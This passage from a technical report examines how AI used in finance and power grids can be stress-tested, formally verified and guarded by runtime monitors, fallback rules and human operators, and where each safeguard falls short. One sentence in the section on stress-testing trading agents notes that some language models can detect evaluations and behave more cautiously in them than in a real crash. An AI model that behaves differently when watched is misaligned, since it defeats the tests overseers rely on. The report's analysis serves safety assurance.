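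The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected that description on 1 April in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but did not announce a dedicated AI stress test. She wrote that the Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes from AI, adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber defences and operations, and working with other countries on simulations of trading agents. Evidence at the time suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but she warned that the risks could grow quickly.

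The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, set out three scenarios for how advanced AI might affect cyber-attacks on finance.

| Scenario | Attack and defence | Effect on the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead | Incidents continue but remain manageable, and firms depend more on AI vendors |
| Alternative | Large firms strengthen their defences, but smaller firms and suppliers lag | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts several firms at once |
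| Worst case | Attackers quickly obtain powerful models, and firms adapt too slowly | Known software flaws pile up, and disruption could spread through payments, trading and settlement |

These scenarios are planning aids, not test results. But the alternative scenario is a useful warning for test designers, because a bank could pass every test of its own defences and still stop working when a supplier fails.

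In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 stress test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise in how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents. The plan partly meets the committee's request, but it concerns sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so a bank could do well in such a test even if its own trading model would make a disastrous decision in a falling market.

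The Bank's work on trading agents is closer to that second problem. Its officials worry about herding, in which many agents buy or sell together and make a price swing worse. Breeden warned of this risk in June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The danger mostly has yet to appear, as the Bank found in July that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, rather than letting them trade alone.

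The Bank has joined the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a simulation to study herding before it happens. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan announced in June for language-model agents to act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The researchers plan to compare the agents with simple rule-based traders, look for what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, see whether the agents amplify a shock, and explore ways to influence them. In late August BIS still listed the project as ongoing and planned to publish its observations in a proof-of-concept report.

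In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another, and used it to study how prompts can generate correlated behaviour. If prompts can do this, a regulator that knows only which model each firm uses could misjudge how similarly the firms will behave.

### What a sector test would need to know

The danger depends on how much the firms have in common, as it does with grid operators that share a reserve model. If 20 funds each have a one-in-ten chance of selling heavily on a bad day, the chance that six or more sell is about 1% if they decide independently and 10% if they all run identical agents. Even with a perfect simulation of the market, a regulator might not know which figure applies.

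To run a stress test on funds that trade with AI agents, a regulator would need to know each agent's model and version, instructions, and data sources. It would also need to know how much each agent may trade without approval and when staff would step in. A fund can give the regulator its own trading limits in confidence, but it may be unable to say which model it depends on, because its vendor might have built the agent on another company's model and kept that company's name secret. The UK's regime for critical third parties is meant to give regulators information about the most important suppliers, but a stress test would require it for smaller ones too.

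Regulators could work around some of this secrecy by letting each fund run its own model during the test. The Bank could send every fund the same opening prices and news, and each fund's agent would return its orders. The Bank would then add up the orders, calculate new prices and send them out for another round. Nobody would have to reveal weights or instructions, and similar behaviour would show up in the orders even if its cause stayed hidden. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the Bank would have to repeat the exercise many times.

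The results would still depend on how far the Bank assumed prices would fall for each billion pounds of sales. They would also apply only to the versions tested, and a vendor could update an agent the following week. Some language models can detect that they are being evaluated, so an agent might trade more cautiously in an exercise than in a real crash. If the agents acted alike in the exercise, the Bank still would not know whether the cause was a shared model, a shared data source or similar instructions. It would need to know the cause to choose a remedy, since replacing a model would do little if the agents were all reacting to the same faulty data.

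The same kind of exercise could work for the 20 grid operators. A coordinator could send them all one simulated storm, ask each how much imported power it planned to rely on, and check whether the total exceeded what any neighbour could spare. The coordinator would first have to get the vendor's customer list.

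## Can safe behaviour be proved mathematically?

However many storms a coordinator simulates, the reserve model will later receive inputs that no test included. Formal verification tries to cover them all at once with a mathematical proof. If *f* is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *S* the set of safe outputs, the task is to prove that

*f*(*x*) ∈ *S* for every *x* ∈ *X*.

For the reserve model, *X* might contain every combination of its 20 inputs within stated ranges, such as temperatures from −25°C to 40°C and wind forecasts up to 8,000 megawatts. *S* might contain every recommendation of at least 700 megawatts. No program can test infinitely many inputs one by one, so a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, calculates with ranges of numbers instead. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in *X* with an unsafe output) or stops without an answer.

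A proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, which makes it attractive for rare conditions. An operator with no records below −12°C can still include −25°C in *X*.

### How a verifier works

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so that ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

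*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose any output up to 1.5 is safe. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each unit in turn. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second's does too, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The true maximum is 1. The first ReLU reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and the second is then 0. Interval bounds are too high because they are calculated as if both ReLUs could reach their maximums together.

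Splitting the problem removes the error. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0 and *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and repeats the process on each part.

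Better bounds can reduce the need to split. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, so

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier proves the exact maximum without splitting. It can do this because the lines include how both ReLUs depend on the same inputs, which is lost with intervals. But the lines are also approximations, since when *z* is 0, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at ½. Such gaps can accumulate over many layers until the verifier has to split.

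Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs could require 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases in practice, because one good bound can settle a large group at once, and many ReLUs are always positive or always negative within *X*. But the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve a large class of famously hard problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

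### From collision avoidance to a yearly competition

Until 2017, verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended this to networks with 300 ReLUs. The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions.

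The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks in about 110 hours, but the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four. The verifier also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it.

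The verifier took much longer when *X* was larger. Around one chosen set of input values, it needed six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each value could vary by 0.01 on the network's scale, and four hours when each could vary by 0.1.

Researchers now compare verifiers each year in the VNN-COMP competition. The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit, often under two minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

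The same tool won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The problems vary too much in difficulty for this total to predict how the tool would do on a particular industrial network.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies images and has 138 million weights. Its 18 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image, and the one-pixel problems leave far less to prove. Many properties of a reserve network with 20 inputs and a few thousand weights could probably be proved. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks once took days of computing, but MathWorks now includes it as an example in its commercial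 engineering software (*Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*).

### Can the verifier be trusted?

Anyone with the network can check a counterexample by running it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, and verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox gave 55 of them. It sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling and searching many inputs, which isn't a proof.

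Another problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of a millionth in judging whether a counterexample broke a property, the number of incorrect or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. An operator could reduce this risk by proving a slightly stronger property than it needs, such as a minimum of 701 megawatts instead of 700.

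*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general remedy. The verifier writes out its proof, and a separate, more reliable program checks it. A mistake in the verifier can then produce a false guarantee only if the checker also fails. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require such proofs eventually.

Proofs that a trusted checker can check matter more as AI takes over writing verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months. If Vibecheck produced such proofs, an operator would not need to know whether a person had reviewed all its code.

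AI systems can also write long mathematical proofs that a program such as Lean then checks. In the small example, an AI system might find that *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂, and so avoid searching through cases. A trained network may have no such shortcut. AI could probably help more with the surrounding work, such as proving that the software that prepares the inputs keeps them within *X*. But a checker confirms only that a proof is valid, and somebody still has to decide whether the statement it proves is the right one.

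### Worst cases on a power grid

AI in power systems is better suited to verification than most other uses of AI because engineers have already written many of the safety limits as equations. Operators regularly calculate the cheapest settings for their power stations that meet demand without overloading lines or pushing voltages out of range. This calculation, called optimal power flow, is slow for a large grid, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it.

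A verifier can then look for the network's worst violation of a limit. If a quantity *c*(*x*), such as the voltage at one point, should stay between *c*_min and *c*_max, the worst violation is

*ν* = the maximum over all *x* in *X* of max(0, *c*(*x*) − *c*_max, *c*_min − *c*(*x*)).

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used an exact optimisation method to find the largest possible violations for a simplified version of the problem. The method becomes too slow for large networks, so later work has proved only an upper limit on the violation.

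In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) did this for grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. They used α,β-CROWN to check whether the violation always stayed below a chosen value, lowering the value after each success and raising it after each failure. They also trained a second set of networks with a penalty on CROWN's estimate of the worst violation. For networks that predict the voltage at every bus, the table shows how far a voltage went beyond its limit, as a percentage of normal voltage.

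| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved upper limit | With penalty: worst in 5,000 tests | With penalty: proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the tested figure and the proved limit. For the 793-bus grid with ordinary training, that means between 1% and 5,300%, a range too wide to be useful to an operator. The penalty narrowed the range to between 5% and 35%. This made the network easier to verify, but it may not have reduced the true worst case, since the worst violation found in testing rose from 1% to 5%.

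Grid operators usually keep voltages within about 10% of normal, so a possible excess of 35% is still too large. Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure might have to fall further before widespread use. They attribute many of the remaining violations to loose bounds and to time limits of 100 to 300 seconds, so more computing might help.

In one case, the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the solutions from the network trained with the penalty would not overload any line for any demand in *X*. With ordinary training, the verifier's limit on overloads was almost 11 units on the grid's standard scale.

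In a second design, the software around the model blocked a proof. The networks predicted only the generators' output and voltage, and a conventional program calculated the rest of the grid's state, which guaranteed that supply matched demand. But the verifier could not analyse the program's repeated calculations, so the researchers could not prove anything about line overloads. In tests on the 300-bus grid, some lines exceeded their limits by more than one unit.

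### What a proof leaves out

A verifier checks only the properties it is given. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty for worst-case violations made the network worse at delivering the power each customer location needed, and the average match fell from about 90% to 85%. The verified limits covered generators, voltages and lines, so a network could satisfy all of them and still leave a town short of power.

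The reserve model has the same problem. A proof that it never recommends less than 700 megawatts is little use in a freeze that requires 2,000. The operator wants to prove that the reserve will always be enough, but that would require the complete specification that nobody can write.

Proving partial properties can still be valuable. An operator could ask for proof that the recommendation never falls when the output of the largest power station rises and nothing else changes. Collins Aerospace contributed similar problems to VNN-COMP, for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. A utility could use such properties to check a model that predicts when a transformer will fail.

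The proof also depends on the description of the physical system. Giraud and colleagues calculated line flows from a fixed map of the grid, so their guarantee would no longer apply to the real flows if a storm cut a line. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice the networks give, but not whether aircraft that follow it will stay apart. Proving that requires equations for how the aircraft move, and repeated calculations because each instruction changes the next input. A separate competition category covers such closed-loop problems (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), whereas VNN-COMP mainly considers a network by itself.

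Real inputs may fall outside *X*. The power-grid study let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so its guarantees would not apply if a cold spell pushed demand to 105%. Software can easily detect readings outside the permitted range, but not false readings within it, such as a wind speed of zero from a frozen sensor. The proof doesn't protect against these false readings.

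The proof no longer applies after an update, because the update changes the weights. For a small network, the vendor could rerun the verifier before each release, although the verifier might fail on the new version. The competition's latest format for stating problems can describe several networks together, so an operator could ask whether an updated model ever recommends at least 50 megawatts less than the old one. Such comparisons are harder to prove because the verifier has to handle the ReLUs of both networks.

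If 20 operators run identical copies, a single proof covers them all as long as their inputs stay within *X*, so no shared fault can make any copy break the property. But a million home batteries could each obey a proved limit of 5 kilowatts and still overload the grid together. Ruling that out would require a proof about the whole group, including how the batteries' owners and the electricity price respond.

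Large language models are much further from useful verification. The language problem in VNN-COMP uses networks with only about 4,000 weights, which sort sentences into two classes, in one version to identify medical questions. A separate model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers rewrote a sentence in several ways that kept its meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifiers then had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

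This doesn't guarantee that every rewording receives the same label, because some may fall outside the box. The box may also contain points that match no sentence. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, has about two million times as many weights. Even a verifier that could handle it would need a mathematical description of a safe reply, and nobody has one for a request such as "summarise the risks to tonight's power supply". Engineers could verify a narrower property, such as whether a command in the reply stays within a permitted range, but that would cover only a small part of what the model does.

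### Proving a property without releasing the weights

A verifier normally needs the weights, since it calculates bounds from them layer by layer. A vendor could run the verifier itself, but customers would have to trust that it had used the right model and reported the result honestly. The vendor could instead let the utilities' shared assessment team run the verifier on the vendor's computers, which is probably the cheapest option if both sides accept it.

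*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a cryptographic alternative called PANDA. The vendor commits to its model's weights, runs CROWN privately and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the bounds correctly from those weights. The proof covers every input within a stated distance of a chosen one, whereas each FlashProve proof covers a single reply.

The vendor doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation inside the cryptographic proof. For example, CROWN searches for good lines to enclose each unit, but PANDA only has to prove that the lines CROWN found are valid. For the common S-shaped units that some networks use instead of ReLUs, checking four points is enough to prove this for the whole range between those points.

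The largest networks tested had 2.9 million weights. A proof took about four to six minutes to produce on one processor core and 10 to 14 seconds to check. CROWN alone took less than half a second. An earlier system for private proofs could handle only about 100 weights.

PANDA inherits CROWN's weaknesses. It doesn't use branch and bound, so it may fail to prove a true property, especially over a wide range of inputs. The vendor could divide the range into smaller boxes and prove each one separately. For a small network that needed 37 seconds per proof, halving the ranges of five inputs would give 32 boxes and take about 20 minutes. Halving all 20 would give about a million boxes and take more than a year on one core.

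The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues found only small differences from CROWN's results in most of their tests, but they have not proved that the guarantee carries over to the original model. The vendor must reveal the number and size of the network's layers, although it could disguise these by adding dummy layers. The timed program left out the steps needed to hide the weights completely. The researchers expect those steps to increase proving time by only a small factor.

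An operator could use the commitment to check that the vendor was running the same model as in the proof, as long as the vendor proved that each recommendation came from the same rounded weights. Each utility would also have to confirm that *X* covered its own weather, demand and equipment.

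## Can a system be kept safe when its model is not understood?

A proof protects the grid operator only against failures that somebody has described in advance. Engineers can also assume that a component might do anything, and surround it with simpler parts that they can check. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed one such design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes so that the instructor can let a learner drive without predicting every mistake.

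### The Simplex design

A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and switching logic that decides which one is in charge. The switching logic is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a model during operation and can overrule it. For the hypothetical grid operator, the neural network is the complex controller, and the simple one could be a written reserve rule like the one described earlier. This rule is allowed to waste fuel, because the simple controller doesn't have to perform as well as the complex one. It only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

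The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. If the car's speed is *v* and its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. A car 50 metres from the wall at that speed hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is already certain. The safe set contains only the states from which the simple controller can avoid the wall indefinitely, so the distance *d* must satisfy

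*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*).

At each step, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would take the system. The command goes through if the result lies in the safe set. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and by definition it keeps the system in the safe set. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever the complex controller does.

The safety argument for Simplex depends on accurate sensors and an accurate prediction of the next state, but not on how the complex controller works. The operator doesn't need the vendor's weights, and doesn't have to repeat the proof when the vendor updates the model. Simplex can therefore limit the harm from both intrinsic and proprietary opacity. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the complex controller.

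The safe set is harder to define for power reserves than for a car. Suppose the written rule relies on power stations that take four hours to start. If those stations are still off at 2 p.m. and will be needed for the 6 p.m. peak, the operator must start them immediately, even if it has plenty of reserve at that moment. The monitor must therefore check whether the rule could still cover the next four hours, so it depends on forecasts of weather and demand.

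If engineers can't work out the safe set in advance, the monitor can simulate the simple controller from each new state and check that the system stays within its limits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also removes the need to verify the simple controller beforehand. The monitor checks each plan the simple controller proposes, and if a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed.

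Designers also have to decide when the complex controller should regain control. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), it never does in the traditional design. Handing control back as soon as danger passes can make the system switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out equipment. A grid operator might instead wait until the model's recommendations have passed every check for several hours.

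### Protecting aircraft from their pilots' mistakes

The US Air Force has used this approach since 2014 to protect F-16s from failures of the pilot, a component that nobody can fully inspect. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover at that moment. When that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it.

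The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved between 2014 and July 2020. In earlier tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 under the test conditions. That would be a poor result for a system flying the aircraft on its own, but it is useful for one that acts only after the pilot has failed.

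The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

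Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, is an encouraging precedent, but its task is unusually clear. Terrain doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case. Grid operators, by contrast, can't look up how much reserve power they will need for tomorrow's storm.

### Limits on outputs

A simpler safeguard is to restrict what the model can do. If *m* is the model's recommendation, software could replace it with

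*r* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *m*)),

so that the reserve *r* never falls below a lower limit *L* or exceeds an upper limit *U*. A physical stop on a valve does the same job. If every permitted output is safe, the operator can tolerate any mistake the model makes. But Adelard points out that a random number generator inside the same limits would be equally safe, so the operator must also show that the AI does something useful.

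A sudden switch or a hard limit can disrupt the task. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends two commands instead. In simplified form, the aircraft receives

(1 − *λ*) × (the pilot's command) + *λ* × (the backup command),

where *λ* rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. On a modified F-16, the system supervised a human pilot through 14 scenarios in five flights. It kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, area and acceleration, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. These flights tested supervision of a person, but the same method could supervise an AI pilot.

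Industrial plants often have protective systems that can guard against a learned controller's errors. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement learning agents now control part of the process that removes acidic gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained them in a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions. In early results, the process used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The announcement doesn't include how often the safety functions had to intervene, which would be better evidence of how safely the agents behave.

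### Adelard's monitors

No fixed minimum reserve is safe in every storm, so the grid operator's monitor must also account for conditions. Adelard's report describes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Check on the reserve model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Is it colder than the model was designed for? | Engineers may be unable to describe the suitable conditions precisely |
| Health | Do the model's internal signals suggest that it is uncertain? | The signals come from the model that may be failing |
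| Behaviour | Is the recommendation outside limits known to be safe? | Strict limits remove much of the AI's benefit |

Adelard also distinguishes the conditions in which the system stays safe from those in which the vendor has shown that the model works. Normal operation should stay within both sets of conditions. If the vendor tested the reserve model only down to −12°C and the operator expects −20°C, the operator's plan includes conditions in which nobody knows whether the model works.

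A monitor is useful only if something can take over when it raises an alarm. Adelard expects a person to take over in most cases, because an ordinary program can seldom do the AI's job. Reserve setting is a partial exception, since an operator can return to a written rule.

In some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A neural network might propose settings for every power station on a grid, and a conventional program could then calculate whether those settings would overload a line. Adelard considers AI easier to justify in such cases, even if many of its proposals fail the check. Deciding how much reserve to hold is less suitable, because the checker would need to know how much is enough.

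### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An environment monitor can easily reject a temperature below the training range, but an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values is harder to notice. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how inputs normally vary together. For two inputs, it is

*D* = √[(*c*² − 2*ρcq* + *q*²)/(1 − *ρ*²)],

where *c* and *q* are how far each input lies from its average, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose *c* measures cold and *q* measures demand, with a correlation of 0.9. On a working day when both are two standard deviations above average, *D* is about 2.1. On an equally cold public holiday with average demand, it is 4.6. If the records followed a bell curve, about one day in eight would be at least as unusual as the working day, but only one in 37,000 as unusual as the holiday.

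The monitor could therefore flag the holiday, but the flag wouldn't show that the recommendation was wrong. A model may handle some unfamiliar days well and fail on some familiar ones.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with a small neural network that finds runways in images taken during landing. It combined three monitors: one checked the aircraft's position and angle, one checked properties of the image such as brightness, and one checked the network's internal activity. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors rejected 48% of the images it got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted, so discarding two-fifths of the images improved accuracy very little.

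The researchers then damaged the images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor that read its internal activity caught only 6% of these errors, down from 20% on undamaged images. The image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything may be the right response when most answers are wrong, but this monitor also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, when the network was right about two-thirds of the time. Under one moderate type of blur, it caught only 16% of errors, because even a monitor independent of the model can check the wrong things.

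These monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist, but more elaborate methods have also struggled. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.54 and 0.70 at predicting a robot's failures, where guessing would score 0.5. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) found little work on verifying such detectors for safety-critical uses. Adelard advises operators not to rely heavily on these detectors.

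### How many errors get through?

Suppose the reserve model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 recommendations, or about 10.5 times a year. If a monitor catches 99% of these errors, one gets through about every nine and a half years. Adding the monitor therefore seems an easy way to make the system 100 times safer.

That calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well in all conditions. If a fraction *s* of the errors happen under stress, the number that get through each year is

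10.5 × [*s*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)],

where *k* is the share of errors caught under stress and *h* the share caught at other times. The table assumes that half the errors happen under stress.

| Caught in ordinary conditions | Caught under stress | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | One in 9.5 years |
| 99% | 50% | 2.7 a year |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 a year |

In ordinary weather, the monitor in the second row misses a tenth as many errors as the one in the third, but over the whole year it misses more than twice as many. An operator who tested them only on ordinary days would therefore buy the worse monitor.

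A monitor tends to fail along with its model when both depend on the same thing. If ice jams a wind sensor at zero, a monitor that reads the same sensor will also report calm air. If the vendor built the monitor and the model from the same records, and those records include nothing below −12°C, both may fail in colder weather. The monitor's independence from the model therefore matters more than its average accuracy. An independent monitor might estimate the wind from the output of nearby turbines, and be built by a different supplier from different records.

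To show that a monitor catches 99% of errors, the operator would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. At 10.5 errors a year, that would take 28 years, or 57 years if only errors under stress counted. Engineers can speed this up by feeding the monitor artificial dangerous recommendations. But these may be easier to catch than real errors, especially if the tests leave out faults that mislead both the model and the monitor.

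The operator must also count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of sound recommendations, it will raise about 1,050 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Even if it catches every dangerous error, only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

### Can people take over?

Those alarms may go to control room staff. Adelard warns that people can come to ignore an AI system that raises too many false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine. They can also trust a system too much because it worked well in the past, even though conditions have since changed.

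Experiments suggest that over-reliance on AI can be severe. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

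Operators also need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulated automated car needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A grid operator has five minutes between recommendations, so reacting quickly matters less than working out what has gone wrong. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had control almost at once but misunderstood the situation, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later.

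There is some evidence that people lose skills they stop using. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so other changes might explain part of the fall. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

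These studies come from clinics, cars and cockpits, so they are only indirect evidence about power grids. CISA and its partners list over-reliance and lost manual skills as risks for industrial operators, and advise keeping a way to run the process without AI. The pilots' results suggest that setting the reserve by hand on one calm day a month would keep staff familiar with the procedure, but that they would also need to practise in simulated storms where the model gives plausible but bad advice.

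### When there is no safe state

Many fallback plans depend on a safe state, a condition the system can retreat to without causing harm. A car can usually stop and a plane can circle, but a grid can't stop without cutting off its customers, and a hospital can't pause a patient's breathing while engineers examine a ventilator. In such cases the fallback must keep the service running, possibly for days. The grid operator could return to its written rule, but in a severe freeze the rule might require more reserve than the working power stations can supply. If the model had left those stations cold that morning, switching to the rule in the evening would be too late to start them.

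A fallback that is safe for one site can cause a shock when many sites use it at once. On 22 July 2026, a transmission line fault disturbed the voltage in northern Virginia, and data centres there switched to backup power, as their protective equipment was set to do. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that the first wave removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM estimates the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in its history.

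The grid suffered no serious harm. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and that operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. No AI model caused the event. Power Magazine argues that no individual setting was wrong, and that the data centres reacted together because companies had copied the same designs from site to site.

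Twenty operators with the same reserve model and monitor could cause a similar problem. If one storm triggered every monitor and each operator's fallback rule required 500 megawatts more reserve, they would together try to buy 10,000 megawatts within minutes, perhaps from the same few power stations. They could switch to the fallback rule at different times, but some would then follow a suspect model for longer. They could also agree beforehand who would get the spare power, but they would need to know who else used the model.

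Even when the fallback works, the monitor can cancel the AI's benefit. Suppose the model usually recommends 300 megawatts less reserve than the written rule. If the operator always uses the higher figure, the model can sometimes add reserve but never save fuel. If the monitor allows recommendations up to 50 megawatts below the rule, the operator gets at most a sixth of the usual saving. Allowing 150 would raise that limit to half, but someone would first have to show that the lower reserve is still enough in a storm.

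## What evidence do regulators ask for, and can they obtain it?

Test results, a monitor and a backup rule each give the hypothetical grid operator some reason to rely on its reserve model. An assurance case explains in writing how they combine to support that reliance, so that people outside the company can look for weak points. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore oil and gas companies to produce such cases, which it calls safety cases. It also requires them for nuclear sites.

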